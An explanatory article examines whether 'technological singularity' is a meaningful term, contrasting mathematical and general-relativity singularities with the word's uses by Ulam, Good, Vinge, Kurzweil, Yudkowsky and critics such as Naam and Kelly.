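# Whether "technological singularity" is a scientifically meaningful term

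## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time at which machines outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work and technology changes too fast for people to follow or foresee. Writers on technology borrowed the word from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or stops behaving regularly. In physics, it is a place where a theory stops giving answers. Much of the argument over the borrowed term is about whether a singularity has to involve an infinity, and what kind of growth could become infinite at a definite date.

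### Division by zero

The simplest example is the function 1/x, which has no value at x = 0. As x approaches 0 from the positive side, 1/x grows without limit: it is 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01, and a million at a millionth. Even so, 1/0 is undefined rather than infinite, because division undoes multiplication: 6/2 is 3 because 3 × 2 is 6. So 1/0 would have to be a number that gives 1 when multiplied by 0, and there is no such number, since anything times 0 is 0. On the negative side, 1/x falls without limit as x approaches 0, reaching −100 at x = −0.01, so no single value at 0 could join the two branches.

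Mathematicians therefore leave 1/0 undefined. They can build number systems in which 1/0 equals an extra "point at infinity", but that point does not obey ordinary arithmetic (infinity minus infinity, for example, has no value). When they write that 1/x "goes to infinity" at 0, they mean that 1/x is never infinite, but its size exceeds any given bound once x is close enough to 0.

Some singularities involve no unlimited growth. The absolute value of x, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers, has a V-shaped graph with its corner at 0. The slope is −1 to the left of the corner and 1 to the right, and it is undefined at the corner itself. Mathematicians count the corner as a singularity even though the function is finite everywhere.

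Mathematicians distinguish three cases in which a function has no value at an isolated point. Strictly, the classification applies to functions of complex numbers (the numbers that include a square root of −1), but examples with ordinary numbers show the differences. Below, e is the constant 2.718..., and angles are in radians.

| x | sin x / x | 1/x | e^(1/x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 1 | 2.718 |
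| 0.1 | 0.998 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.99998 | 100 | about 2.7 × 10^43 |
| −0.01 | 0.99998 | −100 | about 3.7 × 10^−44 |

The function sin x / x gives 0/0 at x = 0 but approaches 1 from both sides. This singularity is removable, because setting the value at 0 to 1 makes the function continuous there. The function 1/x has a pole at 0, meaning that its absolute value grows without bound near that point, but multiplying by x removes the singularity. The function e^(1/x) has an essential singularity at 0, which multiplying by a power of x cannot remove. As x approaches 0, the function grows without bound from the positive side and shrinks to 0 from the negative side. Over the complex numbers, within any distance of 0, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every value.

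Removable singularities show that a formula can divide by zero and still describe something smooth. The only way to find out whether it does is to look for a better formula.

### Growth that reaches infinity at a date

Claims about technology concern quantities that change over time. If x is such a quantity, dx/dt is the rate at which it grows. The most familiar law of growth is dx/dt = x, where the rate equals the size, as with money at compound interest. If x is 1 at time 0, the solution is x = e^t, which doubles every 0.69 units of time. It exceeds 22,000 by t = 10 and has 44 digits by t = 100, but it is finite at every time.

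No date on an exponential curve is special, either. The "knee" where the curve seems to turn sharply upward on an ordinary chart moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiples, the curve is a straight line.

If the speed is now the square of the size, so that dx/dt = x², then x grows faster as it gets larger, and its percentage growth rate rises too. The equation is easiest to solve by following y = 1/x. By the chain rule, dy/dt = −(1/x²) × dx/dt = −1. If x starts at 1, y also starts at 1, then falls at a steady pace and reaches 0 at t = 1. Since x = 1/y, we get x = 1/(1 − t), which has a pole at t = 1.

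| t | dx/dt = x | dx/dt = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.716 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.718 | undefined |

Growth of the form C/(t_s − t), with C a constant and t_s the date of the pole, is called hyperbolic growth, and the pole is a finite-time singularity. In the example, x grows without bound in a finite time because each doubling takes half the time that remains. It goes from 1 to 2 in half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 in a quarter, and from 4 to 8 in an eighth, and the infinite sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... is exactly 1. The formula 1/(1 − t) gives numbers again after the pole (−1 at t = 2), but they don't predict x, because the solution that started from x = 1 ends at t = 1 and the equation gives no way to continue it past that point.

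The square is not a special case. Take the general law dx/dt = k x^(1+ε), where k is a positive constant, x starts at some positive value x0, and ε measures by how much the power exceeds 1. The same trick works with y = x^(−ε), which changes at the constant speed −kε. If ε is greater than 0, y falls in a straight line from x0^(−ε) to 0, and x becomes infinite after a time

1/(k ε x0^ε).

If ε is 0, x grows exponentially. If ε is negative, x grows more slowly, roughly as a power of t. In both cases x stays finite forever. It reaches infinity in finite time only if ε is positive, and any positive value is enough.

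With k and x0 both equal to 1, a smaller ε delays the blow-up, from t = 1 for ε = 1 to t = 10 for ε = 0.1 and t = 100 for ε = 0.01. At t = 1, the curve with ε = 0.01 is at 2.73, while the plain exponential, which has no singularity, is at 2.72, a gap of half a per cent. Someone with ordinary, noisy measurements of this early stretch could not tell the two curves apart.

A small change to the equation can also remove the singularity. If some resource runs short as x nears 100, so that the equation is dx/dt = x²(1 − x/100), x reaches 10 at about t = 0.92, slightly later than the hyperbola does. It reaches 50 at about t = 1.03, after the hyperbola has diverged, and 99 at about t = 1.08, then slowly approaches 100 without exceeding it. Someone who had fitted dx/dt = x² to the early values would have predicted the timing of the steep rise almost correctly, but would have been wrong to predict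 that x becomes infinite.

### Two zeros in the formula for a black hole

Physics has its best-known singularities in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which treats gravitation as a curvature of space and time together (spacetime). The theory's basic tool is the metric, a formula that turns differences in coordinates, the labels people put on places and times, into actual distances and durations. For the empty space around a spherical mass that does not rotate, Karl Schwarzschild found the metric that the mathematician Roger Penrose (1969), in *Gravitational Collapse*, wrote as

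ds² = (1 − 2m/r) dt² − dr²/(1 − 2m/r) − r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²).

Here m is the mass, in units where the speed of light and the gravitational constant equal 1. The coordinate r serves as distance from the centre (a sphere at r has area 4πr²), and θ and φ are angles like latitude and longitude. The formula divides by zero at r = 2m, where the second term divides by 1 − 2m/r, which is 0, and at r = 0, where 2m/r is undefined.

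The radius r = 2m is about three kilometres for a body with the Sun's mass and a little less than a centimetre for one with the Earth's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009, substantively revised 2025). Schwarzschild's formula holds only outside the body, and the Sun and the Earth are far larger than these radii, so neither zero arises for them. Both arise for a body that has collapsed to within this radius for its mass and become a black hole.

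The fault at r = 2m turns out to lie in the coordinates. Something similar happens at the North Pole, which has no longitude because all the meridians meet there, though the ice is no different from the ice around it. Penrose replaced the time coordinate t with v = t + r + 2m log(r − 2m), a substitution he credited to Arthur Eddington and David Finkelstein, and obtained

ds² = (1 − 2m/r) dv² − 2 dr dv − r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²).

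The new formula does not divide by 1 − 2m/r, and it holds for every r greater than 0. Physicists call this kind of fault a coordinate singularity, because a change of coordinates removes it. Similarly, sin x / x is undefined at x = 0, but setting its value there to 1 removes the problem.

No such repair works at the centre, and *Lecture Notes on General Relativity* explains how physicists tell the difference. The components of the curvature depend on the coordinates, so a large component may mean little. But the components can be combined into scalars, single numbers that are the same in all coordinates, and if one of these grows without limit, the singularity is real. None of them does at r = 2m. The centre is called a curvature singularity because the curvature grows in proportion to 1/r³ toward r = 0, as Penrose noted in 1969, so each halving of r multiplies it by eight.

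Curvature acts on a falling body as a tidal force, stretching it in one direction and squashing it in another. At r = 2m this force is finite, and it is weaker for larger black holes. According to Penrose, the tidal force there would kill a person if the black hole had a few times the mass of the Sun, but above a hundred million solar masses it would be no greater than the tidal force on someone falling freely near the Earth's surface.

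The surface r = 2m is the event horizon, a boundary that no signal, not even light, can cross from the inside. An astronaut who falls toward it crosses it in a finite time by her own watch and notices nothing unusual at that moment. A distant colleague receives her signals at longer and longer intervals and never sees her cross.

For decades physicists called the surface at the Schwarzschild radius the "Schwarzschild singularity". *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* (Senovilla and Garfinkle, 2014) recounts that the cosmologist Georges Lemaître recognised early on that this singularity was fictitious and disappeared with a change of coordinates, but that the confusion lasted almost another forty years. Einstein argued in 1939 that matter could never shrink to that radius, the same year that Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder published a model of a star collapsing through it. Thirty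 years later Penrose called the old name misleading and recommended "event horizon". Physics has therefore had its own misnomer of this type, since no physical quantity is infinite on the surface that was called a singularity.

### Penrose's theorem and paths that end

The curvature at the centre might also have been an artefact, produced by the perfect spherical symmetry of Schwarzschild's solution. In a spherical collapse, all the matter falls toward one point, but a real star is lumpy, and its parts might miss one another. *Gravitational collapse and space-time singularities* (Penrose, 1965) showed that once collapse has passed a certain stage, departures from spherical symmetry cannot prevent a singularity.

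He marked that stage with what he called a trapped surface. If a sphere emits a flash of light from every point at once, the light normally forms two shells, one that moves inward and shrinks and one that moves outward and grows. When the sphere is a trapped surface, gravity is so strong that both shells shrink. The definition requires no symmetry, and because it rests on inequalities (both areas decrease), a trapped surface remains trapped after a small disturbance.

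In the modern version that Senovilla and Garfinkle give, the theorem has three premises. The first is that spacetime contains a trapped surface. The second is that gravity focuses light and does not scatter it, which holds in Einstein's theory as long as energy is never negative. The third is that there is an "instant of time", unbounded in extent, whose state determines everything before and after it. It follows from these premises that the path of at least one ray of light ends after a finite length and cannot be continued.

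The first step of the proof applies the blow-up rule for growth. Let θ be the rate at which a thin bundle of light rays spreads out, so that θ is negative when the bundle narrows. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (Romero, 2026) outlines the proof, in which θ falls along the rays at a rate of at least θ²/2. This matches the rule with k = 1/2 and ε = 1. A bundle that starts to narrow at the rate θ0 must therefore reach θ = minus infinity within a distance of 2/|θ0|, which follows from the formula 1/(k ε x0^ε) with x0 = |θ0|.

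That infinity is harmless, because it means only that the rays meet at a focus, as sunlight does behind a magnifying glass. Senovilla and Garfinkle point out that the same thing happens in flat spacetime, which has no singularity. Penrose therefore needed a further step. If every ray could continue indefinitely, the focusing would make the boundary of the region that the trapped surface can influence closed and finite in extent. The unbounded "instant of time" rules out such a boundary, so at least one ray cannot continue indefinitely.

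The theorem's conclusion involves no infinite quantity, and Romero stresses that the theorem does not imply that curvature diverges anywhere. According to *Light Rays, Singularities, and All That* (2019), people call the result a "singularity theorem" because they presume that the ray ends for the same reason as it does in Schwarzschild's black hole. Penrose's paper helped make a path that ends the standard definition of a singularity in general relativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller on such a path would "run out of world" after a finite time.

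The definition is indirect because more direct ones fail. A singularity cannot be examined as a point in spacetime, because spacetime consists only of regular points. Unlimited curvature is not a reliable test either. The side of a paper cone is flat, since it can be unrolled, yet a line that runs into the tip has no regular continuation. Some spacetimes have singularities of this kind, with no curvature nearby.

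A path through spacetime can end without there being a singularity. If someone cuts a hole in a flat sheet of paper, every line that used to cross the hole now stops at its edge, but only because a piece is missing. Physicists therefore first ask whether they can extend the spacetime, and count a path as incomplete only if no extension would let it continue. This is the geometrical version of the test for a removable singularity.

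Even so, according to the encyclopedia, there is no generally accepted strict definition. Some specialists think physics needs one. Others, including Robert Geroch and colleagues in a 1982 paper, hold that general relativity is fully viable without a precise notion of singular points and that the choice of definition should depend on the problem at hand. A scientific term can evidently remain in use without an exact definition. This one does because physicists can work out which paths end in any particular spacetime, and after how long.

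### Whether the infinity is real

Very few physicists expect an instrument near the centre of a black hole to register infinite curvature. In most branches of science, singular behaviour in a theory is a sign that someone has applied the theory beyond its range. The encyclopedia gives several older examples. Newton's law of gravity implies an unlimited potential at a point particle, and the theory of light as rays implies singular brightness where rays focus. Nobody takes these as facts about the world, because matter is not made of Newtonian point particles and light at a focus behaves as a wave.

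Many physicists treat the centre of a black hole the same way. The idea was already in Penrose's 1965 paper, which said that if actual physical singularities are not to occur, at least one of four things must hold inside the collapsing object: energy is negative somewhere, Einstein's equations fail, spacetime is incomplete, or the concept of spacetime loses its meaning at very high curvature, possibly because of quantum effects. Penrose added that the difference between the four was partly one of attitude. Half a century later, Senovilla and Garfinkle read the singularity theorems as very solid evidence that general relativity needs corrections under extreme gravity.

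Romero goes furthest, arguing that the singularity theorems apply to models of spacetime, not to spacetime itself. In his view, a singularity is the incompleteness of a model rather than an object. He reports that philosophers of science and many physicists now widely share this view. He criticizes writers who treat singularities as things, including one philosopher who says the Big Bang singularity emitted particles.

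Some dissenters accept general relativity's implication that spacetime may have edges. The common hope that a quantum theory of gravity will remove singularities is also unproven, and the encyclopedia cites work by Aron Wall that raises serious problems for it. But the dissenters, too, have to argue from a theory, because no one has observed a singularity. The case for one is always that some set of equations has no solution beyond a certain point. The pole of the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) likewise follows from an equation, dx/dt = x², and whether anything in the world has such a pole depends on whether that equation still holds when x is very large.

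Singularities in physics also limit prediction. In a 1976 passage that Romero quotes, Stephen Hawking wrote that all known laws break down at a singularity because they presuppose an ordinary spacetime, so one cannot predict what will come out of it. Romero rejects the idea that a singularity is a thing from which something unpredictable could emerge, but he agrees that physicists can assert nothing about what lies beyond the edge of their model until they change it.

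An event horizon restricts knowledge in a different way. General relativity holds on both sides of it, so an astronaut who has crossed can keep checking the theory against her instruments, at least for a while. People outside can no longer receive her signals, though their theory still covers where she is. She cannot tell by measurement when she crosses, because the horizon's position depends on the whole future of the black hole, including matter that has yet to fall in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no combination of local measurements could locate it.

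General relativity breaks down at the central singularity, inside the horizon, for the astronaut as much as for anyone else. Better physics might remove the singularity without removing the horizon. In 1969 Penrose thought it possible that quantum phenomena dominate deep inside a black hole, and he expected that nobody outside would be able to see the difference.

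## How the word came to be applied to technology

### Ulam's memoir of von Neumann

The use of "singularity" for the future of technology goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and electronic computing. After von Neumann died in February 1957, the American Mathematical Society asked his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, to write a memoir of him. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

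The passage is one sentence long and gives no date for the conversation. The sentence before it quotes von Neumann directly, but this one has no quotation marks, so readers cannot tell whether von Neumann or Ulam chose the word. Ulam sent a first draft of the memoir to Robert Oppenheimer at the end of December 1957, and the copy filed with the letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) already contains the sentence.

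The singularity here is a point in human history at which a way of life ends. Ulam named no quantity that would become infinite and did not mention machine intelligence, although von Neumann had spent part of his last years studying automata theory and the nervous system.

Ulam and von Neumann both knew "essential singularity" as a technical term for erratic behaviour such as that of e^(1/x) near 0 in the complex numbers. Applied literally to history, the term would imply that no trend holds near the singularity, which is hard to reconcile with steady acceleration. There is no evidence that either man meant this, and "essential" is also an ordinary adjective. Ulam used other mathematical terms loosely. On the next page, he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his expectations through "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical method for extending a function beyond the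 region where a formula first defines it.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument that later writers attached to the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

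His premises support only a weaker conclusion, that the machine could improve on its own design if a better design exists. They don't determine how much better each successor would be or how long each round of improvement would take, and the kind of growth depends on both. Suppose each machine is twice as capable as the one before. If every generation takes a year, capability grows exponentially and is finite at every date. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... equals 2, and capability has a finite-time singularity. If the gains shrink, so that the first machine adds half a unit of capability, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, the total gain never exceeds one unit.

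Good's argument is compatible with all of these outcomes. His word for the process, "explosion", does not imply an infinity either, since an ordinary explosion is fast but ends when the fuel runs out.

### Vinge's black hole

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the word. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus* in which he said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest example is a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls that piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

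In the *Omni* piece, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as "impenetrable" as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and people would no longer understand the world. He added that the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed an intervening nuclear war to keep its world intelligible.

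Vinge's 1983 comparison is with the centre of a black hole, although later accounts often connect his idea with the event horizon. His image combines features of both. General relativity fails at the centre, which suits a failure of understanding, but the word "impenetrable" better suits the horizon, which hides the interior from people outside. On either reading, human understanding breaks down, and Vinge did not say that any quantity becomes infinite.

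Vinge (1993) gave a fuller definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center in March 1993. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence through computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

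In the 1993 paper, Vinge also quoted Ulam's sentence as a paraphrase of von Neumann. He wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", though Ulam's text does not establish that he did. Vinge added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity". He then quoted Good's argument and said that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway", but later in the paper he described the "intellectual runaway" itself as the essence of the Singularity. The term therefore covered both the arrival of a new kind of mind and the rapid process that would follow, even in the paper that made it widely known.

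His descriptions of that process do not settle its mathematical form. He called it an "exponential runaway", but exponential growth never reaches a singularity. He expected more intelligent successors to arrive on ever shorter time scales, which could produce a finite-time singularity if the intervals shrank fast enough, but he did not specify how they would shrink. He also compared the process to the shock in a compressible flow, such as the front ahead of a supersonic aircraft. In the usual idealised equations, pressure and density jump at a shock but remain finite on both sides.

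Vinge (2005) explained why he had chosen the word in his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. He wrote that a singularity in mathematics is a place where "some regularity property is lost", and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, he wrote, it is a place where the rules profoundly change. His account of the mathematics is correct, as the corner in the graph of the absolute value of x shows. But he gave this explanation more than twenty years after he first used the word, so it is weak evidence of what he had in mind in 1982. A 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of early predictions, is better evidence. Vinge said there that he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

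By 2005 Vinge had softened this to "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He also allowed for a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years whose beginning and end might be debatable. Such a transition would have no definite point at which anything becomes singular. His reading list for the talk included a paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette on finite-time singularities in population and economic data, and he noted that they approached the near future "from a very different direction". He therefore knew of the literal sense and kept it separate from his own.

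### Kurzweil and division by zero

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to connect the term with division by zero, although he did not expect anything to become infinite. He explained his reasoning most clearly in a conversation he published three years before his best-known book.

*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002) begins with definitions. Max More, a philosopher and advocate of using technology to move beyond human limits, described one kind of singularity as a "wall" or "prediction horizon", beyond which people can no longer say anything useful about the future. He himself expected a "surge", a historically fast transformation in which the rate of change need not approach infinity. Kurzweil replied that to him a wall implies infinite change, "that is, a mathematical Singularity", which turned More's limit on what people can foresee into a claim about the rate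 of change.

Kurzweil then set out his own model. Let W be knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt is proportional to W, so both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The resulting double exponential eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential but is still finite at every date.

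Kurzweil fitted a curve of this kind to the computing power that $1,000 bought during the twentieth century and estimated that the Singularity would come around 2045. His formula gives about 2 × 10^24 calculations per second for that year, with a doubling time of about eight months, down from about fourteen in 2000. It also gives finite values for every later year, and the curve has no special feature at 2045.

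The roboticist Hans Moravec had objected to the model in an email to Kurzweil in February 1999, arguing that independent discoveries multiply one another's effects. One may halve the computation a task requires, while another doubles the number of gates that fit in a given space. He therefore proposed that V grows as e^W. With constants left out, the equation dW/dt = V has the solution V = −1/t, where t is negative before the singularity and V goes to infinity as t approaches 0. In Moravec's model dV/dt = V², the simplest equation that produces a finite-time singularity.

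The two men agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. But Kurzweil found that a small change to his own model also produced a pole. If the power of each computer and the spending on computers both grow in proportion to knowledge (W), total computing power grows as W², and W becomes infinite at a definite time. Any power of W above 1 is enough for a pole, so Kurzweil was right that whether a model has one can depend on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". He did not treat the infinity as a forecast, and assumed that the formulas stop just short of it.

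Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, brought the mathematical comparison to a much wider readership. In the first chapter he explained the word using the function y = 1/x and its division by zero. In the epilogue he described a mathematical singularity as a value "beyond any limit—in essence, infinity". This description fits a pole, but not singularities such as a corner, where the function stays finite. Critics such as Ramez Naam object to the term because of the same association with infinity.

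In the book's first chapter, Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would remain finite but become so extreme that the changes would look like a rupture in human history. In the epilogue, he denied that the Singularity would reach infinite levels of anything measurable. So the function 1/x illustrated where the word came from, while he based his forecast on exponential and double exponential growth. He used "singular" to describe how the pace of change would appear to people who could not keep up with it.

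Earlier publications had linked infinite growth to the future of society before this illustration did. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues used "singularity" for a date at which a formula for world population becomes infinite, and Moravec's −1/t appeared in the 2002 conversation. Kurzweil's book is nevertheless a main source of the explanation that now accompanies the term.

A year after the book, Kurzweil explained the metaphor differently. The writer Kevin Kelly had criticised his arguments about exponential growth, and Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that the metaphor was "not to a point of infinity" but to the event horizon of a black hole. Densities at the horizon are not infinite, he noted, but it is difficult to see past it from outside. This is close to More's prediction horizon, which Kurzweil had earlier equated with infinite change.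 The explanation by infinity has still persisted. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), in an account of Kurzweil's forecasts, traces the name to a point where a function breaks down, usually because it has "shot off toward infinity".

| Author | Year | What becomes singular | Is infinity claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam | 1958 | Human history, as a way of life ends | No |
| Good | 1965 | Machine intelligence, though he wrote of an "explosion" | No |
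| Vinge | 1983 and 1993 | People's understanding and their models of the future | No |
| Moravec, in More and Kurzweil | 1999, published 2002 | Knowledge and computing power | Yes, within a model |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The pace of change as people experience it | Only in the mathematical analogy |

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory and risks of AI, complained in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) that people were mixing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He divided the ideas into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

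The school he called Accelerating Change, with Kurzweil as its main advocate, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

Yudkowsky called the second school Event Horizon and attributed it to Vinge. Its core claim is that minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind from anything people have known. Its strong version is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to work out what it would do.

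Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop is like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.99, a single improvement would produce about 100 in total, counting itself, and the process would die out. If it were 1.01, the thousandth round alone would contain about 21,000. Yudkowsky expected such a process to create minds far more powerful than human ones before it reached physical limits, so even his strong claim does not involve an infinite quantity.

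In his view, the core claims support one another. Accelerating technology would bring smarter minds sooner, those minds could accelerate it further, and both would make the future stranger. The strong claims tend to conflict. Moore's law, for example, describes the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Extending it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast 2099 contradicts the claim that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because minds that run at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than the old trend.

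Yudkowsky did not spell out the conflict between the other two schools, but it follows from his definitions. The idea that self-improving machines will rapidly become superintelligent is a prediction about the period after machines surpass people. Anyone who holds the strong Event Horizon claim has to reject that prediction or limit the claim to the details of what such machines would do.

Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word and called the Event Horizon thesis its original meaning. But Ulam had used the word earlier, in a sentence that Vinge himself quoted in his 1993 paper. Vinge also began that paper with accelerating progress and adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, so it contains the core claims of all three schools, not only the Event Horizon thesis.

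Yudkowsky argued that a use of the word counts as a school of thought only if it has premises and a conclusion that goes beyond the definition. As a counterexample, he cited an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, which defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. He asked what else followed from that definition. The Extropians called this moment an inflection point, the place on an S-shaped curve where the rise is steepest, and a smooth curve has no mathematical singularity there.

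## The view that the word is a misnomer

### Naam's objection

Some critics think that none of these meanings justifies the word. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer who taught at an institute called Singularity University, made the case in an essay and a debate. The essay, Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, came out on the novelist Charles Stross's blog in February 2014, and Naam later updated it for his own site. The debate followed that summer, after Erik Sofge, in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, presented Naam as one of the Singularity's most vocal critics. (Slashdot (2014) was discussing Sofge's article on 28 May.) George Dvorsky, a writer for the website io9 who was sure that machines would one day exceed human intelligence, then challenged Naam to the exchange that io9 published as Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*

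Naam began by defining a singularity in mathematics as "a divide-by-zero moment", when a value goes from a finite number to infinity "in an eye blink", and in physics as a breakdown of mathematical models at a black hole. He argued that smarter-than-human AI would change the world a lot but would not send any graph to infinity, because being twice as smart as a person would not enable a machine to make itself infinitely smart. He therefore considered the word wrong and too grandiose. In the essay he made the same point about digital minds at or above human level, which he called "a big deal" but not a vertical asymptote, the vertical line a curve approaches as it goes to infinity.

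Definitions alone cannot justify the middle step. One doubling of intelligence does not imply infinite intelligence, but an endless chain of doublings at ever shorter intervals could, as with the machines in Good's argument. Naam himself summarised Vinge's scenario as such a chain, with successors arriving in less than a second, then a millisecond, then a microsecond. He dismissed it because he expected the difficulty of designing better minds to grow faster than the minds improved, which is a claim about research rather than about the meaning of the word.

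He told Dvorsky that he believed "100%" in the possibility, in principle, of smarter-than-human intelligence, whether through AI or through "uploading", the copying of a human brain's structure into a computer. But he thought it was much harder and further off than enthusiasts did.

His forecast of the timing has held up badly. Naam wrote in the essay that very little work on strong AI (AI with general, human-like reasoning) was under way, because companies had no incentive to pay for it. He told Sofge that the field was "just building better and better specialized systems". Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, disputed the timing the same month, though he thought the question depended on a chain of probabilities that nobody knew precisely. By May 2026, Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, described general intelligence as the goal that had once set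 the AI industry apart, before it narrowed its efforts to coding and AI research. Naam had treated general ability and sentience as if they came together, and he reasoned that nobody wants a car with opinions. He expected strong demand for non-sentient assistants that follow complex instructions, but he did not expect companies to pursue general ability in order to build them. His point about the word still stands, because whether the graph is finite does not depend on when strong AI arrives.

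### Dvorsky's replies

Dvorsky first denied that infinity was the issue, writing, "No one is claiming that." The expected change was a rise from zero to a very high value in a fairly short time, which he called a fast take-off. He had in mind a growing population of expert systems rather than one mind twice or a hundred times as smart as a person. These systems would exceed human skill in many fields and run at speeds and scales beyond human control.

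He was nearly right about what people claimed. Moravec's model did reach infinity, but Kurzweil had written eight years earlier that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". However, the reply supports Naam's case against the word. Naam answered that if nothing goes to infinity, people should stop saying "Singularity".

He then added two complaints about the word's effects. The first was that people confuse one another by using it for very different things. Dvorsky had just done this in the debate, which he opened by treating "Technological Singularity" and "Intelligence Explosion" as two names for one thing, before later defining the Singularity as a limit on foresight. Kevin Kelly, the writer whose criticism Kurzweil answered in 2006, admitted to a similar confusion in what appears to be his own 2026 reply to a reader of his newsletter. He said he had conflated a transition like a black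 hole's horizon with the intelligence explosion that might lead to it.

Naam's second complaint was that the word has a quasi-religious aura, which encourages sloppy and even magical reasoning. People worried about their health, climate change or poverty are told that the Singularity will take care of it. Sofge had gone further and called the idea a faith, "the rapture for nerds". Some believers do fit the description. A commenter on the blog post *You Need A Singularity Like You Need A Black Hole In Your Head* (2014) copied an apparently serious proposal to make "Singularity Denial" a crime. The proposal's pseudonymous author argued that denial could delay the Singularity, that the Singularity will prevent almost all deaths, and that superintelligent machines will decide afterwards who was guilty.

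Such cases show that some people reason this way, but not that the word causes them to. The hope that machines will abolish death resembles a religious hope, whatever people call it. Supporting the complaint would require comparing how people judge the same forecast with and without the word, which neither Naam nor Sofge did.

Dvorsky's second reply was that, as he understood it, the word had always described a "social event horizon", an idea borrowed from cosmology. It meant a blind spot in prediction that exists because we cannot grasp what greater-than-human intelligence would bring. He thought the term acceptable if people kept to that definition. Vinge's talk of an unknowable future supports this definition, though in physics the event horizon creates the blind spot, not the singularity.

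He eventually gave up the word anyway, which delighted Naam. He said it had too many definitions and too much baggage, and that it described what people do not know about the future instead of what they do. Others kept using the word after the two agreed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, published a short story meant to imagine "a positive singularity".

### Kelly's and Walsh's versions of the objection

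Kelly had made a more mathematical version of the objection in early 2006, arguing in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the knee of an exponential curve moves whenever someone extends the chart. If a quantity doubles every year and reaches the top of a chart ending in 2020, its 2020 value is less than a thousandth of the way up a chart redrawn to 2030. Kelly concluded that the singularity is always near and therefore meaningless.

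His argument works against anyone who reads a date off the steep part of an exponential curve, but not against predictions based on hyperbolic growth. If a quantity follows C/(t_s − t), extending the chart does not move the pole at t_s, so forecasters in 1800 and 2000 who knew the equation would name the same year.

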